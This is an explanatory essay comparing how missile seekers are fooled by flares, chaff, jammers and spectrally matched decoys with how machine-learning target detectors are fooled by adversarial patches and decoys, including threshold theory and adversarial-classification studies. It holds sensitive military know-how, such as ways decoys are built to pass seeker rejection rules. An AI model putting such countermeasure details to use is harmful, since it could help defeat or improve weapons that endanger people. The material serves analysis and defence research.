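# Missile seeker deception and adversarial attacks on machine-learning target recognition: how far the precedent carries

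## How a missile seeker and a trained classifier decide what is a target

A missile seeker is the sensor and logic in a missile's nose that find a target and keep the missile steering towards it. Since the 1940s, people threatened by guided weapons have tried to make seekers fail, and the weapons' designers have tried to stop them. A countermeasure is anything the target's side does to make a seeker fail, such as releasing a burning decoy or a cloud of reflecting strips, sending a false signal, or applying a coat of paint. A counter-countermeasure is a feature that a designer builds into the seeker to defeat a countermeasure.

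More recently, armed forces have begun to give part of the same job to learned classifiers. A learned classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that gets its decision rule by fitting to labelled examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. These programs are used in automatic target recognition, in which software finds and names military objects in sensor data. Countermeasures against them include painted vehicles, dummies, printed patterns and false radar returns.

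### A heat-seeking missile, from lock to impact

Hotter objects emit more infrared radiation, so a jet engine stands out against the sky. White (2012), in the introductory US Navy textbook *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures*, notes that a heat-seeking missile needs no beam of its own to find its target. The aircraft's crew may therefore know nothing until the flash of the launch, and then they have a few seconds to respond. The Navy developed the first such missile, the Sidewinder, in the late 1940s, and Nationalist Chinese pilots from Taiwan first used it in combat in September 1958.

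An engagement begins when a pilot or gunner points the seeker at an aircraft and the signal is strong enough to follow. What matters is the contrast between the aircraft and the sky behind it. Leaving aside how the signal varies with wavelength, the contrast that reaches the seeker is

E = τ × (Lt − Lb) × A / D²

where Lt and Lb are the brightness of target and background in the infrared, A is the target's apparent area, D is its distance and τ is the fraction of the radiation that the air lets through. Once E exceeds the smallest signal the tracker can hold, the missile can lock on. At half the distance the signal is at least four times as strong.

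The tracker then has to keep the source in the middle of its view. In the early spin-scan design, a telescope focuses the scene onto a spinning disc with clear and opaque spokes. The spokes chop the target's radiation into pulses, and the timing of the pulses gives the direction in which the target lies off centre. A motor turns the telescope until the target is centred. The spokes are about as wide as the image of a distant aircraft, which gives some protection against sunlit clouds. A cloud may be far brighter than an engine, but it covers several spokes at once and so produces only a weak pulse. A separate control loop moves the wings to steer the missile to a point ahead of the aircraft, where the two meet.

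The tracker follows whatever small bright source lies in its field of view, and nothing in this chain recognises an aircraft. A flare, a burning decoy that draws off a heat-seeking missile, exploits this. Suppose that an aircraft releases a flare four times as bright as itself in the missile's wavelength band. The tracker aims at the weighted average of the two sources, which lies four-fifths of the way from the aircraft to the flare. As the flare falls behind, the aircraft stays four times as far from the aiming point as the flare is, so it leaves the tracker's field of view while the flare remains inside. According to White, most infrared missiles cannot search for a target again after launch, so the aircraft is then safe. If the flare burns out before that, the missile resumes tracking the aircraft. The flare must also brighten while it is still close to the aircraft, and it must not drop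 away faster than the tracker can follow.

The early seeker did not select between aircraft and flare; the geometry determined which one it tracked. Seekers began to select between them when engineers added counter-countermeasures. A flare burns at thousands of degrees, and its ratio of short- to long-wavelength radiation differs from an aircraft's, so a seeker that measures two bands can use this difference to reject the flare. A measured quantity that distinguishes targets from decoys is called a discriminant, and the test that engineers write using it is a rejection rule.

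Chaff and jamming also come up often in this subject. Chaff is a cloud of thin reflecting strips that gives a false radar echo. Navy crews can load it into the same dispensers as flares. Jamming feeds the sensor a false or overwhelming signal. For example, an infrared jammer stays on the aircraft and shines a pulsing source at the seeker, so the tracker computes a false tracking error and swings away.

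### A camera image, from training to strike

A learned detector on a drone is trained on pictures that people have labelled. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) used a detector trained in a typical way. The detector was YOLOv3, a common network for finding objects in images, trained first on COCO, Microsoft's large general collection of photographs, and then on Cars Overhead With Context, a set of pictures of cars from above. Military developers want footage from the front line. Enabled Intelligence, a start-up in Virginia, has added more than 500,000 hours of labelled combat drone video from Ukraine to its library for training military models, according to *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український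 ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026).

In flight, the network processes one frame at a time. It marks out boxes in the image and gives each a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the pixels there resemble the objects in its training pictures. Boxes that score 0.9 do not necessarily hold a target nine times in ten. Someone has to set a threshold. The software treats boxes above it as detections, which it passes to an operator or straight to the flight controls, and ignores the rest.

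A test in *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on training aerial detectors to resist attack, illustrates how the confidence threshold affects what a detector reports. With a printed patch in the scene, an ordinary detector gave the vehicle a confidence of 0.01, a version with some further training gave 0.38, and one trained with the paper's own method gave 0.75. At a threshold of 0.5, only the third would report the vehicle. At 0.3, the second would too, but the ordinary detector would miss it at any usable threshold.

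But a video camera gives the detector many chances. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues calculated that a patch that fooled the detector in 99 per cent of frames would still allow one correct detection every 3.3 seconds on average, enough for good software to build a track. A patch that works in one frame probably works in the next, though, so the correct detections may come in bunches with long gaps between them.

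Detectors also fail with no opponent present. When Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone over woodland and high desert, one of their three detectors often labelled it a building, even without a patch. Two of the three were trained on data that was not designed with desert scenes in mind, and none had a category for Jeeps. Engineers call such inputs out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples the classifier was trained on. Sunlit clouds caused a similar problem for the infrared seeker, but the designer of the spokes knew about clouds beforehand and could explain why the spokes would help.

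### Two errors, two aims

Whatever its sensor, a recogniser can accept a decoy (a false positive) or reject a real target (a false negative). A deceiver can cause the first error by showing something false and the second by hiding something real. Zhang and colleagues describe a scenario in which one army hunts for another's most valuable equipment, and the other army uses camouflage to cause false negatives and decoys to cause false positives. Large numbers of false positives also do harm because people must check each one and may eventually ignore the system altogether.

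Raising the detector's threshold lets fewer decoys through but leaves more real targets unreported, and lowering it does the opposite. With a simple seeker, a single flare causes both errors at once, because the tracker can follow only one point and loses the aircraft when it accepts the decoy. A detector scores each part of the picture separately, so a patch that hides a truck creates no false truck elsewhere, and a dummy in one field leaves the real truck in the next as easy to detect as before. The deceiver may therefore have to hide real targets and create false ones separately.

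A deceiver can also attack a learned classifier with an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose, often slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The definition from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds that the altered input resembles the original. That fits a photograph in which a few pixel values have changed. It fits less well with the patch that Woo and Lee printed for a car roof, which measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and was clearly visible. A person would still recognise the car, but the detector's score fell.

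Woo and Lee's patch is also a physical attack, an adversarial change to the object or scene rather than to the recorded data. NIST's examples include printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier. Physical attacks matter most in war because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, an enemy who could get into a military network and alter the images there could do much worse. They also reserve the term "adversarial attack" for techniques that use AI methods to fool a classifier. They exclude inflatable tanks and camouflage nets because these can deceive people too, but they judge that these plainer methods are often cheaper and more effective.

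How well an adversarial attack works depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the recogniser, including its structure, training data and parameters, while a black-box attacker has no inside knowledge. NIST allows a black-box attacker to submit inputs and read the answers, as anyone can with a commercial online service, but the attacker Zhang and colleagues describe has no access to the model. That attacker must build a stand-in and hope that whatever fools it also fools the real model, which is called transfer. An army facing an enemy's drones is usually closer to the position Zhang and colleagues describe, at least until it recovers a drone. Woo and Lee assume white-box access in order to measure the worst case.

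White puts the seeker's wavelength band first among the things a countermeasure designer needs to learn, and says that an engineer who knows how a missile works can always devise a decoy for it. An opponent who learns how a recogniser decides and changes the input in response is called an adaptive adversary.

### Tracking a chosen target and finding one

Most seekers track a target that someone has already chosen. Some newer missiles lock on only after launch, but even then a radar or a sight in the pilot's helmet normally supplies the target's direction. Many machine-learning recognisers must instead find a target themselves, in a scene that may not contain one.

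Both kinds of weapon now appear in the war in Ukraine. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, separates those that lock on automatically and keep guiding after they lose their operator from those that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, search for and select targets. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the machine vision both armies widely use has so far locked on only after an operator picked the target. The exception it describes is a Russian drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe the operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and the software was to select the exact point of impact. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian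 AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building and never reached them.

This account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined wreckage, and the evidence for autonomy is indirect: no antenna, no radio signals and a small onboard Nvidia computer. But the computer's data was unencrypted, so the experts could read which categories of object the system was meant to attack. That gives anyone planning decoys somewhat more than black-box access.

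People can also limit the search without choosing the target. The Swedish drone described in Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, selected its own target but depended on a map that a human had drawn.

Finding a target is harder than naming it, and test scores can obscure this. Classifiers have named ten types of military vehicle with more than 99 per cent accuracy in images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which maps the ground from a moving platform. But someone had already centred and cropped the vehicle in each image. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network to locate the same vehicles in wider scenes as well as name them, it scored 57 per cent on the usual measure for detectors. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that cropping had made the classifier's task much easier.

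This difference also changes the deceiver's position. Once a gunner has locked on to an aircraft, there is almost certainly an aircraft there, and its crew have seconds to draw the missile away. A drone searching a landscape has no such assurance. Almost nothing its camera passes over is a target, so over thousands of frames even a low false-positive rate can send it towards a tractor or some other false target. A deceiver on the ground can also prepare well in advance, since a pattern painted once can affect every drone that later flies over. After the drone has selected a target, it must still hold it until impact, much as a seeker does.

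### The question

Engineers have had about eighty years to learn how hand-built seekers err when an enemy keeps changing its decoys. Some of those lessons may hold for learned classifiers, though a fitted decision rule may fail differently from a written one. Zhang and colleagues think the electronic warfare of the Second World War is a reasonable guide, chiefly because it shows the importance of quickly noticing that the enemy has beaten a device, withdrawing it and fielding another. But a written rule for rejecting decoys usually rests on a physical fact that its author can name, such as the heat of a flare, whereas a network may rely on patterns that no person has noticed.

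Each kind of evidence on this has its own weakness. Design documents record what engineers meant a seeker to reject, but the details of real missiles are secret, and White could print only general principles. Theory can show what any threshold must sacrifice when the opponent chooses the input, if its assumptions about the opponent hold. Simulations let researchers vary one factor at a time, but the model of the missile or the scene may be wrong. Trials with real hardware remove some of that doubt, but a captive seeker on a van or an aircraft never closes on its target, and a patch on one Jeep covers few of the conditions of a war. Combat includes all of those conditions, but the accounts of it come mostly from the combatants. The history of repairs is the most direct evidence about an adapting opponent, because it records how quickly a beaten recogniser went back into service and how long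 the fix lasted.

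## The design record: rejection rules and the decoys built to pass them

In 1950 Saunders, Smith and Fox of the US Naval Research Laboratory thought they could design a decoy without knowing how the enemy's weapon worked. Their report, *Nonelectronic Countermeasures for Infrared Guided Missiles*, considered a ship under attack from free-falling bombs that steered by heat. They reasoned that any bomb able to home on the ship would instead follow a false target in its view that was slightly smaller than the ship and gave a somewhat stronger heat signal. In 2012, by contrast, White wrote that an effective countermeasure requires detailed knowledge of the particular missile, above all of its tracker.

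Rejection rules account for most of the difference. Saunders and colleagues planned against a device that had none. With each rule that engineers added later, a given decoy would fool some missiles but not others.

The open sources on these rules are textbooks, reviews, manufacturers' material and histories. *History of the Electro-Optical Guided Missiles* (Hpasp, 2016) gives the fullest list. It is an enthusiast's compilation that takes most of its account of flare rejection from David Adamy's handbook *EW 104*, and it is more reliable on principles than on how well any one missile worked.

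### The brightest small source

Saunders and colleagues used as their example a bomb called Dove, which carried four heat-sensitive strips arranged in a cross. A rotating mirror swept the scene over the strips, and any object warmer or colder than its surroundings produced a pulse. The researchers therefore proposed cold decoys too, including a reflecting film on the sea. They preferred decoys to smoke or camouflage because a well-aimed bomb might still hit the ship after its homing device had failed.

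A decoy's size mattered because the bomb's field of view covered less of the sea as it fell. In one example, a small hot ship lies beside a large, cooler rock that gives off more heat in total. From high up, the bomb steers between them. Lower down, the rock fills so much of the view that it becomes the background, so the ship stands out and the bomb may turn towards it in the last moments. An oversized decoy could fail in the same way.

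The spinning disc in early heat-seeking missiles also favoured small sources. The tracker applied no other test, so it followed the brightest one.

Flares had to fit into a small tube. White gives the most common Navy size as a cylinder about 15 centimetres long and less than 4 centimetres across. A source that small can outshine a jet engine only if it is very hot. Flares also have to light almost at once, and they fall behind the aircraft because they have no propulsion. Each of these features helped flares defeat the first seekers, but seeker designers could later measure them to tell flares from aircraft.

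Aircraft also carried infrared jammers, which exploited the same tracker by adding pulses while the spokeless half of the disc covered the aircraft's image. The tracker then computed a direction opposite to the true one. This worked because the early seeker kept the aircraft in view throughout each turn of the disc. Engineers responded by tilting part of the telescope so that its view swept round in a circle. Once the tracker drifts off the aircraft, the aircraft is outside its view for part of each circle, which is when the jammer's pulses would have to arrive to push the tracker further away.

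According to White, no jammer could beat this design in theory, but in practice a strong one could still disturb the missile's flight, and stray reflections inside the optics let some of the jammer's light through. A weak jammer could be worse than none, because its extra light let the missile lock on from farther away.

### The first second after release

A flare has very little time to outshine the aircraft and take over the tracker before it leaves the seeker's field of view. Hpasp puts a flare's deceleration at up to 300 metres per second squared. The early Sidewinder's field of view was four degrees across, or about 140 metres at two kilometres. Seen from the side, a flare slowing at that rate would go from the centre of that field to its edge in about 0.7 seconds.

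Jet engines do not brighten as fast as flares, so engineers designed the seeker to detect a rapid rise in brightness. It measures how much the incoming signal grows over a fixed short interval and stops tracking if the growth exceeds a threshold. Tracking resumes when the brightness drops back to its earlier level, presumably because the flare has left the view. The threshold has to be above the fastest rise a real aircraft can produce, for example when the pilot lights the afterburner, or the seeker will ignore its target. Hpasp associates this rule with the AIM-9M, a version of the Sidewinder that entered production in 1982.

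A flare that brightens more slowly may avoid rejection, but it may also leave the seeker's view before it has captured the tracker. Proietti, in an encyclopedia article on flares, likewise says that the flare must reach its strength in time without brightening faster than an aircraft could. The flare has more time at longer range. At four kilometres the patch of sky in view is twice as wide, and the flare in the example above has about one second. This fits White's judgement that slow-rising decoys work against some missiles, especially at longer range, but are not dependable alone.

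White also considers rise time too weak to identify a flare without other evidence. In his account, a missile may use it to trigger other tests. A decoy whose intensity rises too gradually to set off the trigger may never face the tests that would have caught it.

A flare slows rapidly, so a seeker can also distinguish it from the aircraft by their relative movement. The simplest method is a filter over part of the seeker's view. Because flares fall, the filter dims the lower part, or the lower rear quarter when the missile approaches from the side, and the aircraft becomes the stronger source again. The Soviet Strela-10M, a vehicle-mounted system accepted in 1979, used a difference in trajectory. This rule came into service at about the same time as the rise-time test, and designers could use both.

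A more exact version relies on timing. The seeker has four narrow detectors in a cross, and its optics sweep the target's image over them in a circle, much as Dove's mirror did. When the target is near the centre, its image crosses each detector at a predictable moment. The electronics accept signals around those moments and ignore the rest. As a flare falls away from the target, its image soon starts to cross the detectors at other times, so the electronics ignore it. Hpasp describes a rule of this kind, based on angular movement, in the French Mistral missile, which entered service around 1990.

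Against a seeker that rejects decoys by their motion, a crew can keep releasing flares so that a fresh one is always close to the aircraft, but this empties the dispenser quickly. Makers can also build flares that keep up with the aircraft. Armada International's *Airborne Deception*, a trade-press survey, lists these "kinematic" flares among the answers to such seekers. They remove the difference in movement but are as hot as ordinary flares.

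### The ratio of two wavelengths

The two-band test works because hot surfaces radiate relatively more at short wavelengths. Planck's law gives the brightness of an ideal hot surface as

L(λ, T) = a / [λ⁵ × (e^(b/λT) − 1)]

where λ is the wavelength, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), a is a constant that cancels out below, and b is 14,388 micrometre-kelvins. Dividing the brightness at 2 micrometres by the brightness at 4 micrometres gives

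R = 32 / (e^(3597/T) + 1)

The 32 is (4/2)⁵, and 3597 is b divided by 4. The ratio rises steadily with temperature, from almost zero for cold objects towards a limit of 16.

Distance and size cancel out of R. An engine twice as far away sends a quarter of the signal in both bands, so R stays the same. R therefore separates engines from flares better than brightness does, because a flare designer can increase brightness at will. The effect of the air does not cancel completely, because air absorbs the two bands by different amounts, and the designer of a real seeker would have to correct for this.

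Suppose that an engineer sets the threshold at 2 and tells the seeker to reject anything above it.

| Source | Temperature | R | Result at a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for a whole aircraft | 700 K | 0.19 | Accept |
| Engine part | 900 K | 0.58 | Accept |
| Boundary | about 1,330 K | 2.0 | – |
| Very hot engine metal | 1,600 K | 3.1 | Reject |
| Standard flare | 2,000 K | 4.5 | Reject |
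| Hotter flare | 2,200 K | 5.2 | Reject |

A threshold of 2 is in effect a temperature limit of about 1,330 K. It easily separates the 900 K engine part from the 2,200 K flare, whose ratio is nine times as high. The 1,600 K row comes from Hpasp, who compares a target at that temperature with a 2,000 K flare. (Hpasp gives the flare's ratio as 5.3, but Planck's law gives 4.5.) A threshold of 2 would discard that target along with the flare, so the engineer needs to know which part of which aircraft the missile will see, and from which side.

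Real seekers measure bands rather than single wavelengths. Koch (2010), in *L-166 Review of Expendable Infrared Countermeasures*, written for NATO's munitions safety centre, compares the band from 1.8 to 2.5 micrometres with the band from 3.5 to 4.8. Koch divides the long band by the short, the reverse of the calculation above, and gets 7 to 10 for aircraft and about 0.3 for standard flares. These ratios differ by a factor of more than twenty, a wider gap than in the example, mainly because Koch's aircraft is cooler on average than a single engine part.

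The seeker must also separate the flare's radiation from the engine's. If the flare is four times as bright as the engine at 4 micrometres and both fall on one detector, the combined ratio is about 4.3. From that ratio, the seeker can tell that a flare is present but not where the aircraft is. White describes two solutions: two detectors with different filters, or one detector behind a disc whose segments pass different bands. In the Soviet shoulder-fired Igla, accepted in 1983, the spinning disc sat between two detectors and carried a filter that passed the engine plume's radiation and reflected the flare's. Hpasp, citing a Finnish history, writes that this seeker ignored all infrared flares.

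That can only have referred to the flares in use at the time. If a decoy radiates with the same ratio as the engine, any threshold that accepts the engine also accepts the decoy, so an engineer cannot fix the rule by adjusting the threshold.

Engineers have built spectrally matched decoys in two ways, by making the decoy cooler or by keeping a hot flame and changing what it radiates. For the first, White and Hpasp both describe pyrophoric materials, which react with oxygen in the air. The usual form today is a payload of thin metal foil that spreads into a cloud and smoulders at a dull red heat. For the second, Koch describes flares whose combustion gases emit strongly in the longer band and which avoid producing the glowing carbon particles of a standard flare. Such a flame can be far hotter than an engine part and still give an engine's ratio. The seeker's designers wanted to know the temperature,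 but their instrument measured the ratio, so the decoy makers only had to match that.

A decoy that matches the engine part's temperature needs a much larger area than a hot flare to send the same signal. By Planck's law, a surface at 2,200 K is about 117 times as bright per unit of area as one at 900 K at a wavelength of 2 micrometres, and about 13 times as bright at 4. To send four times the engine part's signal, a hot flare therefore needs about 3 per cent of the engine part's visible area at 2 micrometres and about 31 per cent at 4, while a decoy at 900 K needs four times the area at either wavelength. The cool decoy has to come out of a tube the size of an ordinary flare's, so its foil must spread. The hot flare's smaller advantage at 4 micrometres also explains White's remark that the move to longer wavelengths made high brightness harder for countermeasures to achieve.

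These decoys have other drawbacks. White notes that pyrophoric decoys are usually less intense than ordinary flares and that their output changes with altitude and airspeed. He thinks they suit aircraft that are not very bright, perhaps used alongside hotter flares. Koch warns that some spectral flare mixtures are much more sensitive than the standard mixture and that a few can sustain a detonation.

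Switching to spectral flares can be simple for an air force, though. According to *Advanced spectral flares against heat-seeking missiles*, a product page from the Israeli manufacturer Elbit Systems, the company's spectral flares have the same form and fit as two standard types. If so, an aircraft would need no new dispenser. The page is better evidence of the flares' size than of their performance, since a manufacturer has every reason to call its product effective.

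A 1980s version of the US Stinger missile used ultraviolet as well as infrared. An aircraft reflects little ultraviolet light compared with the sunlit sky behind it, so it appears as a dark spot in the ultraviolet and a bright source in the infrared, and the missile looked for both at once. A flare that burns brightly in both bands fails this test, even if its infrared ratio matches the engine's. To imitate the dark spot, a decoy would have to block a patch of bright sky. The ultraviolet method works only when there is sunlit sky behind the aircraft. An earlier Soviet missile, the Strela-1, had a similar limit because it tracked aircraft by their contrast with the sky in visible light, which worked only against clear sky away from the horizon.

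### Shape and size

A seeker with an array of detectors instead of one can form a picture, and the detail in that picture depends on the distance to the target. Hpasp gives the number of pixels an aircraft covers as the missile approaches: one or two at 10 kilometres, 4 by 4 at 5 kilometres, 20 by 20 at 1 kilometre and 80 by 80 at 250 metres.

A hot flare is so small that its energy falls on a single pixel. A cloud of smouldering foil covers several pixels and can have the right total brightness and the right ratio, but it spreads its energy in a different pattern. The seeker compares the current pattern with one it recorded a short time earlier and rejects a source whose pattern has changed too much, so it needs no stored picture of any aircraft. Caplan's *IR imaging seekers may be very resistant to laser jamming* (2014) describes seekers that locate the target by the aircraft's shape. Both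 methods are possible, but the shape method would fail without accurate information about what aircraft look like, while a seeker that checks for continuity could, at least in principle, accept a false pattern that changes slowly enough. At 10 kilometres both methods have little information to use, because the aircraft covers only one or two pixels, too few to show a shape.

The open literature describes no cheap decoy that defeats these imaging seekers. Hpasp calls the detector array in the British ASRAAM missile immune to flares. White, more cautiously, expects imaging missiles to be the greatest challenge for decoys and thinks that crews may have to combine decoys with jammers. Armitage, speaking for the flare manufacturer Chemring, told the trade publication Airforce Technology that missiles with imaging seekers are harder to fool with decoys but that the firm had the technology to counter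 them. He gave no details that would let an outsider check the claim.

The main alternative is a laser that the aircraft aims at the missile's optics. White thinks laser jammers may be more effective than other countermeasures against imaging missiles, especially as lasers become more powerful, though he says much testing remains. But Caplan modelled how laser light scatters across the array and concluded that dazzle would not be enough.

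Caplan gives two reasons why an aircraft cannot escape a seeker's view while it keeps a dazzling laser on the seeker. The dazzled area does not fill the whole view, so parts of the aircraft may still show at its edges. Brightness inside the area also falls off steadily from the centre, where the laser is, so a simple calculation of the slope leads the missile to the aircraft. Caplan estimates that damaging the detector array would take 100 watts or more, against a few watts for the systems then in use, and he suggests other approaches, such as aircraft that are harder to see in the first place. His argument depends on a model of scattered light, so it would weaken if real seekers lose more of the picture than the model predicts.

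Missile designers have prepared for stronger lasers too. Hpasp reproduces a 1998 patent from the German firm Bodenseewerk Gerätetechnik for a seeker with two prisms in front of its imaging array. When intense laser light arrives, a narrow gap opens between the prisms and reflects the beam onto a less sensitive detector. The missile then steers towards the laser using that detector.

Caplan thinks software makes imaging seekers even harder to counter. The rules for tracking the target and rejecting decoys exist only as code. An opponent can hardly know in advance what the code does, and the missile's owner can change it after the missile enters service. An engineer who captured a missile with a spinning disc, by contrast, could examine the mechanism and find a weakness shared by the whole type.

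### Chaff, speed and false echoes

Radar designers met a similar problem with chaff. It can return a stronger echo than an aircraft, and a radar that follows the strongest echo will then follow the chaff. But the strips are light, with high drag and no engine. RF Essentials, a commercial reference site for radio engineers, notes that a chaff cloud quickly disperses and slows down.

The radar can therefore distinguish an aircraft from chaff by speed, which it can measure directly. An echo from an approaching object comes back at a slightly higher frequency, a change called the Doppler shift. The shift equals twice the closing speed divided by the radar's wavelength. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres, an aircraft approaching at 250 metres per second shifts the echo by nearly 17,000 cycles per second, while a chaff cloud drifting in at 10 metres per second shifts it by fewer than 700. A filter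 that discards small shifts removes chaff, along with hills and buildings.

The rule has a built-in false negative. Only motion towards or away from the radar shifts the echo's frequency, so an aircraft flying across the beam produces almost no shift, and the filter rejects its echo along with the chaff.

A deceptive jammer passes the speed test by copying the radar's signal and returning it with the same apparent speed as the real echo, but a little stronger. A tracking radar keeps a narrow window, called a gate, around the speed or distance at which it last found the target. The jammer gradually changes the false speed or distance, and the gate follows the stronger signal. When the jammer stops, the gate is in the wrong place and contains no echo.

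Small expendable transmitters can do this away from the aircraft. According to Emsopedia, an online encyclopedia of electronic warfare, such a decoy stabilizes within tens of milliseconds of release, finds the threatening radar and runs a countermeasure from its stored library, all in less than a second.

A strip of foil can hardly imitate an aircraft's speed, but a transmitter can do it by shifting the frequency of its signal. Filtering by speed therefore worked well as long as the other side relied on reflectors. The velocity gate has a weakness similar to that of an imaging seeker that compares each picture with the last, since both accept whatever changes gradually from something they have already accepted.

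### What it costs to fake a discriminant

Every rule in this record uses a physical difference between target and decoy that its designers chose and could name. Flares ignite quickly, slow down, burn hot and look like points, while chaff drifts. The opponent's engineers know the same physics and can often guess which difference a new seeker measures. The U.S. Army's *Protecting Army aircraft from missiles involves constant battle to counter adversaries* describes the general method as finding the characteristic that the missile seeks and building something that mimics it.

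A rule therefore lasts for about as long as the property it checks remains hard to imitate, and money is only part of the difficulty. A slower flare loses some of the fraction of a second in which it could capture the tracker. Keeping pace with the aircraft takes propulsion or a steady stream of flares. Matching its spectrum takes more glowing area, and some of the mixtures are dangerous to handle. Brightness was the easiest property to fake, and shape has been the hardest, because a decoy that imitated an aircraft's shape would need to be roughly the size of an aircraft, too large for any dispenser tube.

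Engineers can also make deception harder by combining rules, because a change that helps a decoy pass one rule may make it fail another. The small hot flare is bright enough but has the wrong ratio. Foil can have the right ratio, but a cloud of it slows even faster than a flare and has the wrong pattern. However, each added rule is also one more chance to reject a real aircraft, as with the 1,600 K target and the aircraft crossing the radar beam.

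In practice, crews can release several imperfect decoys instead of relying on a perfect one. White explains that they usually must, because no fielded system can tell a pilot which type of missile is approaching, and the geometry keeps changing as the missile closes. A decoy that fails at 10,000 feet may save the aircraft at 2,000. Crews therefore release mixtures, together and in sequence. Dispensers now support this, and Armada International describes a widely used American model with six pre-programmed sequences for manual use. Space limits the mixture, since a typical Navy dispenser block holds 30 cartridges and each additional type of seeker a crew prepares for leaves fewer decoys for the rest.

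White thinks designers can counter any missile and will eventually defeat any countermeasure, and that time and cost are the critical factors. Cost is harder to judge with a trained detector, because makers who cannot name the property it relies on cannot estimate what an opponent would have to spend to fake that property.

More basically, design documents rely on assumptions about the opponent's equipment. The Planck's law calculation, for example, is only as accurate as the flare temperature used, and an opponent's real flares may be cooler, slower or released in another pattern. For this reason, the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division (1974) reported on tests of American flares against actual Soviet Atoll missiles. Timing also mattered in a simulation at the Naval Research Laboratory, where flares usually defeated the Atoll, but in many cases only if the crew released them within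 a narrow interval.

The AIM-9M's designers built its rise-time test around fast-igniting flares. According to Hpasp, engineers had to upgrade the missile's flare-rejection circuits after the 1991 Gulf War because Soviet flares brightened too slowly to trigger them.

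## Theory: setting a threshold when the opponent chooses the input

Engineers can always move a threshold after a failure like the AIM-9M's. Whether that helps depends on how much targets and decoys still differ in the quantity the seeker measures. For simple cases, statistical theory gives an exact answer.

### The likelihood ratio and its limit

Suppose a seeker combines its measurements of an object into a single score, such as a suitably scaled two-band ratio, with higher scores more typical of decoys. Suppose also that the scores of real targets follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and that decoy scores follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 3, written N(3,1).

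For any score x, the likelihood ratio is how common that score is among decoys divided by how common it is among targets. With these two curves it is

Λ(x) = e^(3x − 4.5)

A likelihood-ratio test rejects an object when this ratio exceeds a set value. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no other test can catch more decoys without rejecting more real targets. The ratio equals 1 at a score of 1.5, where the curves cross. That is the natural threshold if both errors are equally bad and targets and decoys are equally common. The seeker then rejects 6.7 per cent of real targets and accepts 6.7 per cent of decoys.

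Now the opponent redesigns the decoys so that their scores follow N(1,1). The old threshold still rejects few targets, but it lets 69 per cent of the decoys through. The seeker's engineers respond by moving the threshold to 0.5, where the two curves now cross. Both error rates are then 31 per cent.

| Decoy scores | Threshold | Real targets rejected | Decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(3,1) | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
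| N(1,1) | 1.5 | 6.7% | 69% |
| N(1,1) | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| N(1,1) | −0.5 | 69% | 6.7% |

Any rule based on the score treats two objects with the same score alike, and after the redesign many targets and decoys have the same score. If the average scores of targets and decoys are d standard deviations apart, the two error rates add up to at least 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. This minimum is 13 per cent when d is 3, 62 per cent when d is 1, and 100 per cent when d is 0, which a coin toss would achieve. Moving the threshold shifts errors from one column of the table to the other but cannot bring the total below the minimum.

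Adding a second measurement can restore the separation. If the second discriminant is independent of the first, the combined separation is √(d₁² + d₂²), so one with a separation of 2.8 would bring the seeker back to about 3. The opponent would then try to defeat the second discriminant too.

The best threshold also depends on how common targets are. A drone searching a landscape may meet 99 decoys and other false targets for every real one. At that ratio, even with the original separation of 3, the threshold that minimises mistakes is about −0.03, which discards 51 per cent of real targets. If the separation falls to 1, the threshold falls to −4.1 and the drone discards practically everything. A commander who wants it to attack at all has to accept more mistakes than this minimum and decide how much worse it is to miss a target than to hit a decoy.

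### A game with prices

The opponent in that example could move the decoys at will. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models an opponent who incurs a penalty for each change. The paper studies spam email but lists aerial surveillance of camouflaged targets among similar problems.

Their filter is a naive Bayes classifier. It calculates a likelihood ratio for each feature of a message, such as the presence of a word, and multiplies the ratios as if the features were independent. Adjusting the product for how common spam is gives the odds that the message is spam. The filter blocks the message if the odds exceed a threshold set by the utilities of correct decisions and of the two kinds of error. Suppose a correct decision has a utility of 1, delivering a spam message −1 and blocking a legitimate message −10. The threshold is then (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5. If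 blocking a legitimate message has a utility of −1,000, the threshold is about 500.

The spammer knows how the filter works and what each change to a message costs. The spammer's best strategy is to find the cheapest set of changes that lowers the odds of spam below the threshold, and to make them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.

In the seeker example, suppose that a successful decoy is worth 20 to the opponent and that lowering its score by one unit costs 10. The opponent gains by lowering a score by up to 2 units, so the 69 per cent of decoys that would have scored below 3.5 now pass the threshold of 1.5. If a unit costs 40, the opponent gains by lowering a score by up to only half a unit, and 16 per cent pass the same seeker. A designer who expects an opponent should therefore judge a discriminant by how much it costs to fake as well as by how well it separates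 today's decoys.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481, while a filter that took the spammer's best strategy into account missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, anticipating the spammer helped less. The ordinary filter missed 408, and the one that anticipated the spammer missed 164.

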